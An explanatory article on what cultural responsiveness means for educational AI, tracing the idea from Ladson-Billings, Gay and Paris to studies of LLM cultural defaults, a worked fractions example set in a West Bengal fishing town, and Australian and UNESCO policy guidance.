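# Cultural responsiveness as a requirement for educational AI: what it means and how it has been measured

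## Culture in teaching and the AI systems now used in schools

Culturally responsive teaching uses students' cultural knowledge, experience and ways of communicating as resources for learning. Education researchers in the United States developed the idea for human teachers from the early 1980s onward, focusing mostly on students whom public schools had served badly. Schools now also use educational AI, meaning artificial intelligence systems that teach, give feedback, grade or write teaching materials. Researchers, school authorities and governments increasingly want those systems to suit the cultures of the students who use them. The meaning of that demand depends a good deal on what "culturally responsive" meant before it was applied to software.

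### Culture and its stand-ins

In this literature, a culture is a set of practices, beliefs and ways of speaking that people share and keep changing. In *Culturally Relevant Pedagogy 2.0*, the educational anthropologist Gloria Ladson-Billings (2014) gives the example of Hmong families in the upper Midwest. The oldest generation grew up in Laos, the next spent its youth in transit through countries such as Thailand, and the youngest has lived in the United States from birth. All three generations are Hmong, but a teacher who had memorized one list of Hmong customs would still misread many of the children.

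Schools and researchers use race, nationality and language as proxies for culture because they can record and count them. Race is a classification that societies apply to people, largely by ancestry and appearance. Nationality is membership of a state, and people who share a language may have little else in common. Each gives some evidence about a person's culture, but the evidence is not conclusive. Much of the AI research uses such proxies openly. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, match each culture to one country because they lack finer data, and Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, do the same with ten countries. In such studies, a finding about "Indian culture" is strictly a finding about the label "India".

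### Three classroom traditions

Around 1981, anthropologists began to describe teaching that fitted students' home cultures as "culturally appropriate", "congruent", "compatible" or "responsive". They attributed students' difficulties to a mismatch between how children talked at home and how teachers talked at school. In *But That's Just Good Teaching! The Case for Culturally Relevant Pedagogy*, Ladson-Billings (1995) objected that few of these studies considered African American students, and looked for teachers who already succeeded with them. She asked African American parents to name exceptional teachers, asked principals separately, and approached the nine teachers named on both lists. Eight agreed to interviews, unannounced visits and filming.

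At first she could find no common method among the eight teachers. Some ran regimented classrooms, and others let lessons grow out of whatever students brought up. But they shared ways of thinking about their students, the community and knowledge, which suggests that such teaching is hard to recognize from a list of techniques. From this finding she developed *culturally relevant pedagogy*, which sets three criteria.

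The first of Ladson-Billings's three components is that students must achieve academically. In Margaret Rossi's sixth grade, everyone learned algebra, and students who did not know their number facts got calculators. Second, students must keep or develop cultural competence, which Ladson-Billings later described as appreciating their own culture while becoming fluent in at least one other. Patricia Hilliard had her second graders bring in rap lyrics and used them to teach rhyme scheme, alliteration and figurative meaning. Third, students must develop a critical consciousness, the ability to question the social order that produces inequality. Several of the teachers had their classes examine why their textbooks were out of date while middle-class schools had newer ones, and write to the local newspaper about it. Ladson-Billings told Will and Najarro (2022) in an interview for *Education Week*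 that the components had not changed.

Geneva Gay's *culturally responsive teaching* focuses more on instruction. Gay (2000), in *Descriptive Characteristics of Culturally Responsive Teaching*, defines it as teaching that uses the knowledge, experiences, "frames of reference, and performance styles" of students from different ethnic groups to make lessons more meaningful and effective for them. Gay's 2002 article *Preparing for culturally responsive teaching* states the underlying assumption that students learn academic material more easily and thoroughly when it is set within their own experience. This is an empirical claim that needs evidence. The components described in the article include curriculum content, how teachers communicate, and how they build a caring classroom. Political critique is less central to this definition than to Ladson-Billings's three criteria, under which a class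 that scores well and feels at home but never questions anything meets only two.

Django Paris proposed *culturally sustaining pedagogy* in 2012. He objects to treating home culture as a bridge that students cross to reach the dominant culture and then leave behind. He wants schools to sustain students' languages and ways of life as an aim in its own right. A teacher who welcomes a student's dialect only until the student can manage without it might count as responsive under Gay's wording, but would not meet Paris's standard. Ann Lewis, another of the eight teachers, came closer to Paris's aim. Her students wrote and spoke in their home language, then translated into standard English, and by the end of the year they used both better.

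Ladson-Billings welcomed the revision, partly because she was frustrated with how her own theory had been applied. She had watched well-meaning teachers look for cultural examples to add to a prescribed curriculum while rarely discussing school closings, incarceration or other issues that affected their students' lives. Olivera-Aguilar, Rikoon and Hamilton report survey findings consistent with her complaint in *Culturally Responsive Education and Assessments in U.S. Schools*. In their national survey of 1,087 teachers in November 2022, 71 percent said their school gave moderate or major emphasis to topics relevant to the cultures represented in it. The same share thought it very important or essential that schools foster a commitment to social justice, but only half felt very or extremely confident supporting students in this, and 14 percent said it was not part of their job.

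A related idea is *funds of knowledge*, which Luis Moll and colleagues published in 1992 after working with Mexican-origin families in Tucson, Arizona. A household's funds of knowledge are the knowledge and skills it has built up in order to live, for example in farming, building, trade or medicine. Teachers learned about them by visiting homes and asking. The idea is a useful corrective to the stand-ins described above because the information comes from the family itself rather than from a category it belongs to.

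Scholars distinguish these traditions more carefully than schools do, though not all scholars insist on the distinctions. Gay considered the thinking behind the various labels virtually identical and chose "culturally responsive" as a preferred term. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, examined 15 American tools for judging how culturally responsive such materials are. Its report *Evaluating Materials for Culturally Responsive Practices* (2022) found that the terms have distinct academic definitions that practitioners often ignore; teachers in one focus group used "relevant" and "responsive" interchangeably for an hour. Only seven of the 15 tools defined their terms, and those seven used nine different terms. Two schools can therefore ask for "culturally responsive" materials and mean quite different things, from a wider range of faces in the pictures to lessons in how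 power works.

### What educational AI does, and how it learns about a student

Most current educational AI runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. LLM tutors answer students' questions and ask their own. Teachers use LLMs to draft lesson plans, worksheets and quizzes. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examines LLM comments on student writing, and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines LLM grading of essays, mathematics and programming. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) covers another use, tracking students' progress.

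The teachers Ladson-Billings studied went to their students' churches and sports events and used the local beauty parlors. An LLM has only its input text and the patterns it learned in training. Information about a particular student can enter that text in several ways, some of them unintended.

The most obvious source of information about a student's culture is the prompt, the instructions that a teacher, a student or the company behind the product supplies. A teacher may type that a lesson is for recent arrivals from Guatemala. The software can also store a profile of facts from a school record or earlier conversations and insert them into each new prompt. General-purpose chatbots have such memories too, and Pawar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which the most common entry was the user's name.

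LLMs learn associations between names and ethnic groups from their training text, strongly enough that *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) proposes using LLMs as a research tool for countries without census data on surnames. To test whether names change ordinary answers, Pawar and colleagues added 900 first names from 30 countries to everyday questions about food, clothing and customs. Adding a name raised the share of clothing answers that leaned toward the matching culture from about 0.1 percent to 5 percent. The effect was small on average but varied widely. Japanese and Korean names had strong effects on Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo, while some models gave fewer culture-specific suggestions for Swedish or Canadian names than for no name. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

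The last route is the student's own writing. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, show how much a short English essay can give away. They masked names, places and nationalities, then placed before each essay a sentence stating that a learner whose first language is, for instance, Turkish wrote the text. For each candidate language ℓ they computed

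$$S(\ell)=\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid c_\ell, x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is each successive word or word fragment of the essay, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $c_\ell$ is the opening sentence naming the language. The score measures how predictable the essay becomes on the supposition that its writer grew up speaking ℓ, and the highest score wins. With nine languages to choose from, so that guessing would succeed 11 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 70B picked the right one for 92 percent of essays in a collection averaging 193 words each.

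No tutoring product runs that calculation during an ordinary lesson. When the researchers simply asked a smaller Llama model to name the language, its accuracy was roughly half what they got from the same model's scores. So a model can contain information that doesn't appear in its replies. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap in conversations. They included hints, such as a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac, and asked several models where the user came from. The models were right around 80 percent of the time with one hint and almost always with two, yet they were much slower to switch to that country's units of measurement when answering a question.

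Planted hints are easier for models to pick up than cues in real conversation, though. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, about 7,500 real conversations between people and chatbots and asked it to state seven facts about each person. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency, and not for ethnicity, religion or education. The two results are compatible because a first language leaves traces in nearly every sentence a learner writes, whereas a person's religion may never come up. This suggests that deleting names from student work removes one signal but leaves the linguistic ones in place.

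### Why a model may default to one culture

When a prompt doesn't indicate a culture, the model's answer still has to assume something about how people live. Researchers usually give three connected reasons why that assumption tends to be Western, and often American. First, developers train LLMs mostly on English-language text from the internet, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the models absorb the social norms and political leanings in it. Second, the dominance of English affects what a model learns about other countries, because English texts about them are often written by outsiders. Third, after the initial training, developers commonly have people compare or score answers and adjust the model toward the ones they prefer, so the model picks up the raters' preferences. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites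 the 2023 OpinionQA project, which compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that models tuned in this way leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated, high-income respondents. These explanations are plausible, but comparisons with surveys cannot show how much each one contributes. Measuring that would require comparing models whose training differs in only one respect.

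The skew itself is easier to demonstrate. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,261 short scenarios built from published profiles of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do with it; the documented norm is to set it aside and open it later. The researchers gave each scenario to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B with and without the country's name. Two other LLMs judged whether the advice matched the norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time.

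When the prompt named no country, 40 to 52 percent of the free-form answers matched. The rate was 22 to 26 points higher for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other seventy countries. Naming the country cut that gap to 7 to 9 points, mostly by improving the answers for those seventy. Arif and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal activity shifted when the prompt named each country. "United States" shifted it least in all three models, as would be expected if the models were already processing the scenario as American.

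These models are fairly small, the scenarios concern etiquette rather than schoolwork, and a national profile hides the variety within a country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found a related tendency in larger systems by putting personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a five-point scale applied by LLM judges, their advice was more individualist than local survey answers by 0.76 points on average. For Japan, however, the advice was more group-minded than Japanese respondents are, perhaps because the training text preserves an older picture of the country. The models that Miao and colleagues tested mostly declined to guess a user's country without hints. They named the United States most often when they did guess, but they preferred metric units, so their defaults were not American in every respect.

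Telling a model more about a student helps only to the extent that the information is true. Arif and colleagues also ran the scenarios with the country named and a false norm added, for instance that Indonesians open gifts on the spot. Matching answers fell to 18 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma, and 43 percent for Qwen, lower in every case than with no cultural information. When the researchers cut the internal connections through which the false sentence could affect the answer, Llama and Gemma returned to roughly their rates without that sentence. The models had the right norm available but used the false one, so a teacher's mistaken note about a student's culture, or an outdated line in a stored profile, could well end up shaping the lesson.

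## What makes an educational AI culturally responsive

### Tutors built before language models

Researchers tried to adapt teaching software to culture well before language models existed. They started with intelligent tutoring systems, which set problems, follow a student's steps and give hints. *Making Intelligent Tutoring Systems Culturally Aware* (Blanchard and Frasson, 2005) drew on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on a few cultural dimensions, including power distance (how far people accept differences in power) and individualism (how far people see themselves as individuals rather than mainly as members of groups). A designer could use the scores for a student's country to configure the tutor. *Culture in Computer-Based Learning Systems* (Baker, Ogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2003 system with four versions, one of them for cultures that are collectivist, accept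 large differences in power and dislike uncertainty.

The scores had some predictive value. In one experiment reported by Baker and colleagues, students in large online courses wrote down their goals and likely obstacles before starting. Those from individualist countries were then more likely to finish than those from collectivist ones, and a second study found the same. But other predictions failed. Students from collectivist countries participated less in course forums, although they might be expected to participate more. Students in Mexico, Costa Rica and Brazil who received a tutor designed for individual use immediately formed groups and entered answers together, while students in the Philippines, which has a similar collectivism score, did not. The strongest evidence against the scores is a reanalysis of Hofstede's own data, in which nationality accounted for only about 2 to 4 percent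 of the differences in individuals' values. Those data also came initially from adult employees of a single multinational company, which makes them a weak basis for deciding how to talk to children.

Tutors that ignored culture weren't necessarily neutral. An earlier survey had shown that Western societies supplied most of the authors and research participants in leading psychology journals. *On the WEIRD Nature of ITS/AIED Conferences* (Blanchard, 2012), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, examined ten years of the field's conference papers, and its results suggested a similar bias in tutoring research. If designers test their ideas about motivation or help-seeking mostly on Western students, a "standard" tutor may already fit one culture better than others. The problem can arise within a country too. Baker and colleagues cite software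 for detecting students' emotions that was trained on urban and suburban American students and worked much worse for rural ones.

Later work moved away from national scores. *Designing Culturally-Aware Tutoring Systems with MAUOC* (Blanchard and Mizoguchi, 2014) proposed a formal vocabulary of cultural concepts for designers to use. In *Fifth International Workshop on Culturally-Aware Tutoring Systems (CATS2014)*, the workshop's organizers, Blanchard, Gasparini and colleagues (2014), wanted strategies for groups not defined by national borders, such as those that differ in wealth or access to technology. An eighth workshop, CATS2026, is planned for Seoul in June 2026. Perhaps the neatest solution came from a computer science tutor that Baker and colleagues describe. Students used a "cultural density" slider to set how many local objects and how much local language appeared in the lesson,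 so the designers no longer had to decide how much local culture each student would want.

### Three definitions and one class

An imaginary class makes it easier to see what more recent definitions require. It is a Standard 5 class in Kakdwip, a fishing town in West Bengal, India, where the children speak Bengali and have their lessons in it. The teacher wants them to practice taking a fraction of a remainder, and an AI lesson writer offers an American problem:

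> Sarah baked a tray of brownies for the bake sale. She sold 1/2 of the tray in the morning and 1/3 of what was left in the afternoon. A full tray brings in $24. How much money did Sarah take in?

She sold 1/2 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 of the tray, so the answer is $16. A tutor that relied on Hofstede's scores might address these children more formally than American children, but it would still give them a problem about brownies.

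In *Culturally Responsive Personalized Learning*, written for the American testing organization ETS, Ober, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave the most general of the three definitions. They objected that designers of personalized learning systems, even systems that respond to students' emotions, often assume that learning is "universal and culture neutral". Under their working definition, culturally responsive personalized learning acknowledges how students' "personal, social, cultural, and linguistic contexts" influence their experience of education and their opportunities to benefit from it. It also adapts instruction to students' strengths while trying to meet each student's needs within those contexts.

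Six principles fill this out:

- **Agency and choice:** students can choose between tasks, topics or ways of answering.
- **Dynamic adaptation:** the activity and the feedback adjust to each student's past work and interests.
- **Lived experience:** the content connects to what students know from inside and outside school.
- **Social movements:** students can apply the subject to issues that movements for justice have raised.
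- **Shared power:** students, teachers, school leaders and community partners help to make decisions, including the choice of materials.
- **Collaboration:** students work with one another.

Replacing the brownies would therefore be only a small part of the job in Kakdwip. Parents or other people from the town would also need a say in what the lesson writer produced. Half of the principles on the list, though, apply to any good tutor. A program could offer choices, adjust to past work and put students in pairs without any cultural content. Ober and colleagues set no minimum number of principles that a program must meet. They present the framework as a starting point that needs empirical support, and they concede that software will struggle to represent students who belong to several cultural groups at once and whose identities change.

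Nyaaba, Zhai and Faison (2024), in *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment*, define cultural responsiveness more narrowly, for science test questions. Their framework has five tenets: Indigenous language, Indigenous knowledge, race and ethnicity, religion, and family and community. Religion is the most distinctive. A question about evolution, for instance, should let students show that they understand the science without making them choose between their beliefs and a good mark. Families and community experts should check the cultural content, though they need not write the questions. The researchers chose these tenets largely because generative AI seemed able to support them, and left gender and socioeconomic status to future frameworks. This is sensible when planning a tool, but it is a doubtful basis for defining cultural responsiveness, because students' needs don't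 depend on what the software can do.

The researchers then built the framework into a customized version of ChatGPT that asks the teacher questions before it writes anything. They compared it with an ordinary prompt to GPT-4o, asking both for questions about predators and prey for students in Ghana, the United States and China. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o mostly suggested that students think of a predator and its prey from their own region. The customized tool produced traditional stories of lions and antelopes for Ghana, Native American views of wolves for the United States, and Taoist or Buddhist ideas about the Amur tiger for China. No outside experts reviewed the questions and no students answered them. Nyaaba and colleagues note that the tool treated each country as culturally uniform. Most American children are not Native American, so the wolf question seems unlikely to draw on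 their experience.

Warner, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole products in *REAL Mathematics Digital Design Companion*, a guide written for WestEd, an American education research nonprofit. Its intended readers are developers of mathematics software, the officials who buy it, teachers and researchers. The guide names five characteristics of culturally responsive mathematics teaching. Such teaching values students' racial and cultural identities, gives them a say in their work and a sense that they belong, develops their critical consciousness, draws on a range of perspectives, and keeps academic success as a main aim. The guide turns these characteristics into things to look for across eight domains, from the framing of a lesson to work with families. For example, the software should not make tasks simpler because a student did badly early on, and students should have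 a chance to contest the AI's judgment of their work.

AI products should also meet six conditions: openness about where they use AI, explanations that students and teachers can understand, teachers' authority over AI output, ongoing audits for bias, minimal data collection, and no surveillance. Warner and colleagues intend the guide for improving products rather than checking compliance. They also suggest that districts use it to evaluate software before adopting it, but because the guide has no scores, each district will have to decide how fully a product must meet it.

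The three definitions share vocabulary but differ in content. Only Nyaaba and colleagues make religion a tenet. They have no equivalent of critical consciousness, which WestEd lists explicitly and Ober and colleagues approach through social movements. WestEd is the most explicit about keeping the mathematics challenging. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's national AI strategy, examines whether tools reflect learners' "linguistic, cultural, and educational realities", which include the curriculum and the differences between urban and rural areas. In *Cultivation of human centered artificial intelligence*, Samuel, Brennan-Tonetta and colleagues (2023) use similar words for a different subject. They propose a culturally adaptive way of teaching students about AI, which they distinguish from using AI to teach.

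The definitions sometimes conflict. *AI-Agents for Culturally Diverse Online Higher Education Environments* (2025) uses "culturally responsive tutoring" to mean tutoring by a system that reads a student's tone of voice, face and gestures and adjusts its manner. WestEd's conditions on data collection and surveillance would count against such a system, or at least require a good reason for using a camera. It also may not work everywhere. Baker and colleagues report that trained Mexican observers at a Mexican middle school could not agree well enough on what students were feeling, although the same observation method had worked in six other countries.

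### Four versions of the fractions problem

The teacher in Kakdwip can ask for the brownie problem in several forms. The simplest is a translation, in which the sentences are in Bengali but Sarah still sells brownies for dollars. This helps children who read little English a great deal, and may decide whether they can attempt the problem at all. But translation meets the language tenet of Nyaaba and colleagues and very little else.

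A surface adaptation changes names, foods, places or currency but not the content or method. Sarah becomes Ananya, the brownies become *sandesh* (a Bengali milk sweet), the bake sale becomes a school fair, and a full tray brings in 240 rupees. The answer is 160 rupees. If software changed only the currency symbol, the whole tray would sell for 24 rupees, well under a dollar. This version is easier to picture than the translation. On a generous reading, it meets Ober and colleagues' principle of lived experience, since one of their sample practices is to use familiar examples. But nothing in it depends on these particular children, so any class in West Bengal could have received it.

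For the next version the teacher has to find something out. Suppose the parents explain that many of them work on fishing boats, and that the crews divide the money from each catch by a fixed rule. The teacher gives the rule to the lesson writer and gets this:

> A boat's catch sells for 2,400 rupees. The owner takes 1/2. The skipper takes 1/3 of what is left. How much do the owner and the skipper take between them?

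The mathematics is the same, and the answer is 2/3 of the money, or 1,600 rupees, but this version uses a fraction of a remainder that the children's families work out regularly. A child who has heard the rule at home knows that the skipper's third comes out of what the owner leaves, which is the step students tend to get wrong. This knowledge helps the child with the mathematics itself, which the sweets could not do.

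The last version uses the fractions to examine a local question, how a boat's catch should be shared. Four other crew members divide the remaining 800 rupees, so each gets 200, or 1/12 of the catch. The class then works out the shares if the owner took 2/5 instead of 1/2. The skipper's third of the remainder would be 480 rupees, and each crew member would get 240. Students ask at home what the owner pays for out of the larger share, such as fuel, nets and repairs, and compare the rules on different boats. Then they argue about which rule is fair. Some students may be owners' children and others the children of crew, so the teacher would have to handle the discussion carefully. Ober and colleagues call for training and support for teachers who take up such topics.

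The four versions rate rather differently under these definitions. None of the three frameworks has a scoring rule, so the entries below are one interpretation.

| Version | Ober and colleagues | Nyaaba and colleagues | Warner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Recognizes students' language but adapts nothing else | Language | Language support, but none of the five characteristics in full |
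| Surface-adapted | Lived experience, weakly | Language, perhaps ethnicity | Some representation, with a risk of tokenism |
| Built on sharing the catch | Lived experience; shared power if parents helped to choose it | Language, local knowledge, family and community | Identity, belonging, perspectives and academic success |
| Used to examine the shares | Adds collaboration and, if the class links it to fishers' campaigns, social movements | Nothing further | Adds critical consciousness |

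The last two versions are equally good under Nyaaba and colleagues' tenets. The third version is still incomplete for WestEd and for anyone who, like Ladson-Billings, treats critical consciousness as essential.

### Qualities that resemble responsiveness

Translation and localization are the qualities that buyers most easily mistake for responsiveness. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In an English problem, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2 percent monthly interest. The Swahili translation keeps both names and the dollars. The study's software then localizes the problem, so that Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. Localization fits material to a country's language, law, curriculum and customs, but it can still miss a lot. Here the software changed the currency but kept the number, and 100 shillings is worth less than a dollar in Kenya and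 only a few cents in Tanzania. That hardly matters for the study, which tested whether models can solve such problems, but a child might well wonder why anyone would charge interest on so little.

In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) told Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as an elementary mathematics teacher in a given country, translate 60 English word problems into one of seven languages, and adapt them to the students' culture. The Bengali versions were for students in India, but 77 of their 101 currency references used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The Hindi versions always used Indian rupees. One Bengali problem replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-search competition on Eid, although egg hunts are not an Eid tradition. The models also kept "third-graders"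 throughout, although the usual term in Indian schools is "Standard 3". These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

A fluent translation can still treat the children of Kakdwip as if they lived in another country. Correct localization would fix that, but it would suit the children only as residents of India. Teaching can also be responsive without translation or localization. Patricia Hilliard, one of the teachers Ladson-Billings studied, used neither when she taught poetry through her students' rap lyrics.

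Personalization means adapting a system to information about an individual student. AutoTutor, a physics tutor that Ober and colleagues describe, adapts its side of the conversation to what students understand and how they seem to feel. It is highly personalized but takes no account of their culture. Baker and colleagues describe an Alaskan mathematics curriculum that Yup'ik elders, teachers and university researchers developed over many years. It teaches geometry and spatial reasoning through fishing, building kayaks and making parkas, and follows community norms such as teaching children only once they have chosen to take part. Unlike AutoTutor, the curriculum responds to a whole community, and it does so without a profile of each child.

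A system can also have cultural knowledge and fail to use it. A model may be able to explain what *sandesh* is, or how fishing crews share a catch, and still write about brownies until told otherwise. Miao and colleagues found this gap in models' choice of measurement units. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), a study based on Nepal's school curriculum, concludes that models know the subject matter well enough to tutor but lack the "pedagogical and cultural intelligence" to do it on their own. One problem it reports is that they explain things through foreign concepts, units and norms. But a tutor with little cultural knowledge could still be responsive if it asked good questions and built on the answers. The teacher in Kakdwip, for example, learned the rule for sharing the catch from the parents.

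Cultural responsiveness also differs from agreement with a population's values, which researchers measure by giving a model survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026), for example, audits how closely models' views of AI in education align with those of teachers in each country. A model could match Indian teachers perfectly on such a survey and still produce the brownie problem, because the survey doesn't test lesson writing. A lesson can also be responsive without agreeing with local opinion. If most adults in Kakdwip think the usual division of the catch is fair, the last version of the fractions problem departs from their view by inviting children to question that division, which is part of what makes it responsive under WestEd's definition.

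Equal treatment is the hardest of these to separate from cultural responsiveness, since most people want both. An AI grader that gives an essay the same mark whatever name is at the top treats students equally in that respect, but it may also give them all the same generic comments and use nothing that any of them knows. A lesson writer that gives one class a problem about boats and another a problem about a bakery treats them differently on purpose. WestEd wants both bias audits and culturally relevant contexts in the same product, which is consistent only if someone decides what may vary. Its safeguards suggest that contexts and languages may differ between students, but the difficulty of the mathematics and the expectations behind it should not. Without that distinction, an auditor could penalize the boat problem as bias or accept a tutor that gives some groups easier work as adaptation.

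### What the word describes

People use "culturally responsive" to describe a single output, a system, the way a system was designed, or the work of a teacher and an AI together, and each use calls for different evidence.

Nyaaba and colleagues' framework is mainly about outputs. A judge who knows the culture can read a test question and decide whether it meets the tenets. For the boat problem, the judge would need to know how crews in Kakdwip divide their money, which many Bengali speakers would not know. Suchdev and Lovato recorded what the models had changed but did not judge whether the changes were appropriate, because neither of their annotators knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. They could still identify the taka as a mistake because it contradicted the prompt.

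Some failures appear only across many outputs, and these belong to the system. One boat problem is a good lesson for a fishing town. If the software gives every Bengali-speaking class a problem about fish, something has gone wrong, though no single worksheet would show it. Suchdev and Lovato measured this kind of narrowing with Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of cases in which a particular name, food or place appears. Entropy is high when many different items appear about equally often, and falls when a few dominate. It fell after adaptation in all 21 combinations of model and language. The average loss was small, about 0.2 bits, but for personal names it was 2.64 bits. That is roughly what would happen if a pool of equally common names shrank to a sixth of its size. The researchers compared the items after translating them back into English with Google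 Translate, which may have merged some distinct words and exaggerated the loss, though this is less likely for names.

Results also depend on the model. All three models made the same type of change to an item, such as replacing it with a local equivalent, in 62.5 percent of cases, but they arrived at the same result in only 33.5 percent. Suchdev and Lovato acknowledge that several substitutes can be equally valid, so disagreement is not necessarily an error. Still, the disagreement means that one good lesson from one model is weak evidence about other models, or even about that model's next lesson. To judge a system, an evaluator needs a large sample of its outputs for many kinds of students, along with the monitoring of different groups that WestEd recommends.

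Ober and colleagues' principle of shared power concerns the design process, so nobody can verify it by reading the product. Suppose the lesson writer had based the boat problem on a guess, from the town's name, that the children's families fish. The worksheet could be identical to the one that began with the parents. Someone who cares only about outputs should rate the two equally, but someone who cares about the process would not, because only the parents who were consulted had a say and could have corrected a wrong rule or asked the school to leave out their pay. Verifying shared power therefore requires a record of who took part, at what stage, and what changed as a result. Ober and colleagues point to a state assessment program in Hawaii whose developers involved community members to establish what they call "cultural validity".

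Finally, "culturally responsive" may describe what a teacher and an AI do together. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) takes this view, arguing that planning and evaluation should start from the local classroom so that the tool fits the class. In *Mathfish* (2024), which tested earlier models on mathematics teaching, one teacher reviewing AI-generated problems commented that the result did not seem "truly culturally relevant" to most American students. The researchers suggested that the teachers' prompts may have said too little about the context in which they taught. If responsiveness is a property of the output, the model failed, but if it is a property of the partnership, the exchange between teacher and model failed, and a better test would have let the teacher explain the class and revise the draft.

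Measuring the partnership between teacher and AI requires watching lessons, or at least comparing the AI's draft with what the class did. The results could differ sharply from a review of the drafts alone. A reviewer who saw only the drafts would probably prefer the boat problem to the plain translation. But a teacher in Kakdwip might start from the plain translation, ask who knows how a boat's crew divides its money, and spend the hour on the answers, while another might put the boat problem on a screen, collect a single number from each child and move on.

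## Who requires it, and what the rules demand

Official texts on AI in schools seldom use the phrase "culturally responsive". They call for inclusion, diverse perspectives or respect for cultural rights, usually in guidance that schools and vendors don't have to follow. The rules with legal force mostly concern privacy, safety and discrimination. An AI tool that writes lessons could therefore comply with nearly all of these rules and still give every class the same problem, whatever the students' cultural backgrounds.

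### From UNESCO to Australian classrooms

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published guidance on generative AI in September 2023. *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, a summary by Cedefop, the European Union's vocational training agency, lists "linguistic and cultural diversities" among the values that UNESCO considers at risk. UNESCO recommends that governments make AI companies include local and Indigenous languages in their training data, and stop systems that promote dominant languages or cultural norms. The advice isn't binding, and UNESCO doesn't specify how much text in a language would be enough.

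Australia's education ministers adopted national guidance a few months later. The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) has six principles and 25 guiding statements. Statement 2.2 calls for uses of generative AI that expose people to "diverse ideas and perspectives". Under statement 4.1, uses should be "inclusive, accessible, and equitable for people with disability and from diverse backgrounds". Statement 4.3 calls for "minimising opportunities for, and countering, unfair discrimination" against individuals, communities or groups. Statement 4.4 calls for respect for the "cultural rights of various cultural groups" and mentions Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP).

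ICIP refers to the rights that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples assert over their heritage, such as stories, designs, languages and knowledge of the land. Copyright protects only part of this heritage, because it usually belongs to an identifiable author and expires, whereas a community may regard a story as permanently its own. Respecting these rights can conflict with the aim of inclusion. A teacher who wants Aboriginal students to see themselves in a lesson might ask a language model to retell a local creation story. If the community restricts who may tell that story, the lesson would satisfy statement 4.1 but not statement 4.4. The model cannot reliably identify who could give permission.

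The taskforce calls the framework "aspirational in nature", and most of its statements don't identify who must act. Only statement 3.3 gives vendors a duty, which is to ensure that users broadly understand how the tools work and how they may be biased. Under statement 5.2, schools' tools should be "tested before they are used", but the framework has no test for inclusion or cultural respect. In *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, Furze (2023) objected that schools cannot control a model's biases or its use of cultural property.

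A parliamentary committee later took a similar view. In the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, it proposed applying some of the statements to technical staff, because ordinary teachers are not qualified to carry them out. It also recommended that tools be trained on data that reflect "the Australian context, including the curriculum and Indigenous knowledge", and that institutions deploying AI be required to audit it for bias. Training tools on Indigenous knowledge could raise ICIP problems unless communities agreed to its use. The Australian Government (2026) supported the committee's recommendation on school funding but only "noted" the other 24.

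The framework's annual review did little to make the cultural statements more precise. The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, which ministers endorsed in June 2025, concluded that the framework had correctly identified existing problems and predicted new ones, such as deepfakes. The review lists equity among six areas for further work but does not discuss culture. The taskforce planned another review for 2025, but the Australian Department of Education's web page, *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, offers only the 2024 one.

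A separate project to set expectations for products may have more effect. Ministers gave Education Services Australia, which education ministers own, 1.8 million Australian dollars for this work. In April 2026, the Australian Government reported that the company was piloting a "Responsible AI standard" with a few software vendors and adding considerations of Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves. If schools eventually have to buy products that meet the standard, vendors could face a cultural requirement that their products can fail.

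### Victoria's rule on imitation

Australia's states run their own school systems, and some of their rules are binding. The Victorian Department of Education (2024) requires schools to direct staff and students not to generate artifacts that "mimic a cultural tradition in a way that is disrespectful or offensive". Its example is an image mimicking the artwork of Koorie people, a name that many Aboriginal people in southeastern Australia use for themselves. The rule could apply to a teacher who decorates a worksheet with AI-generated "Aboriginal" patterns, a familiar kind of surface adaptation. The patterns might not be local, since the dot painting that many people associate with Aboriginal art comes from Central Australia.

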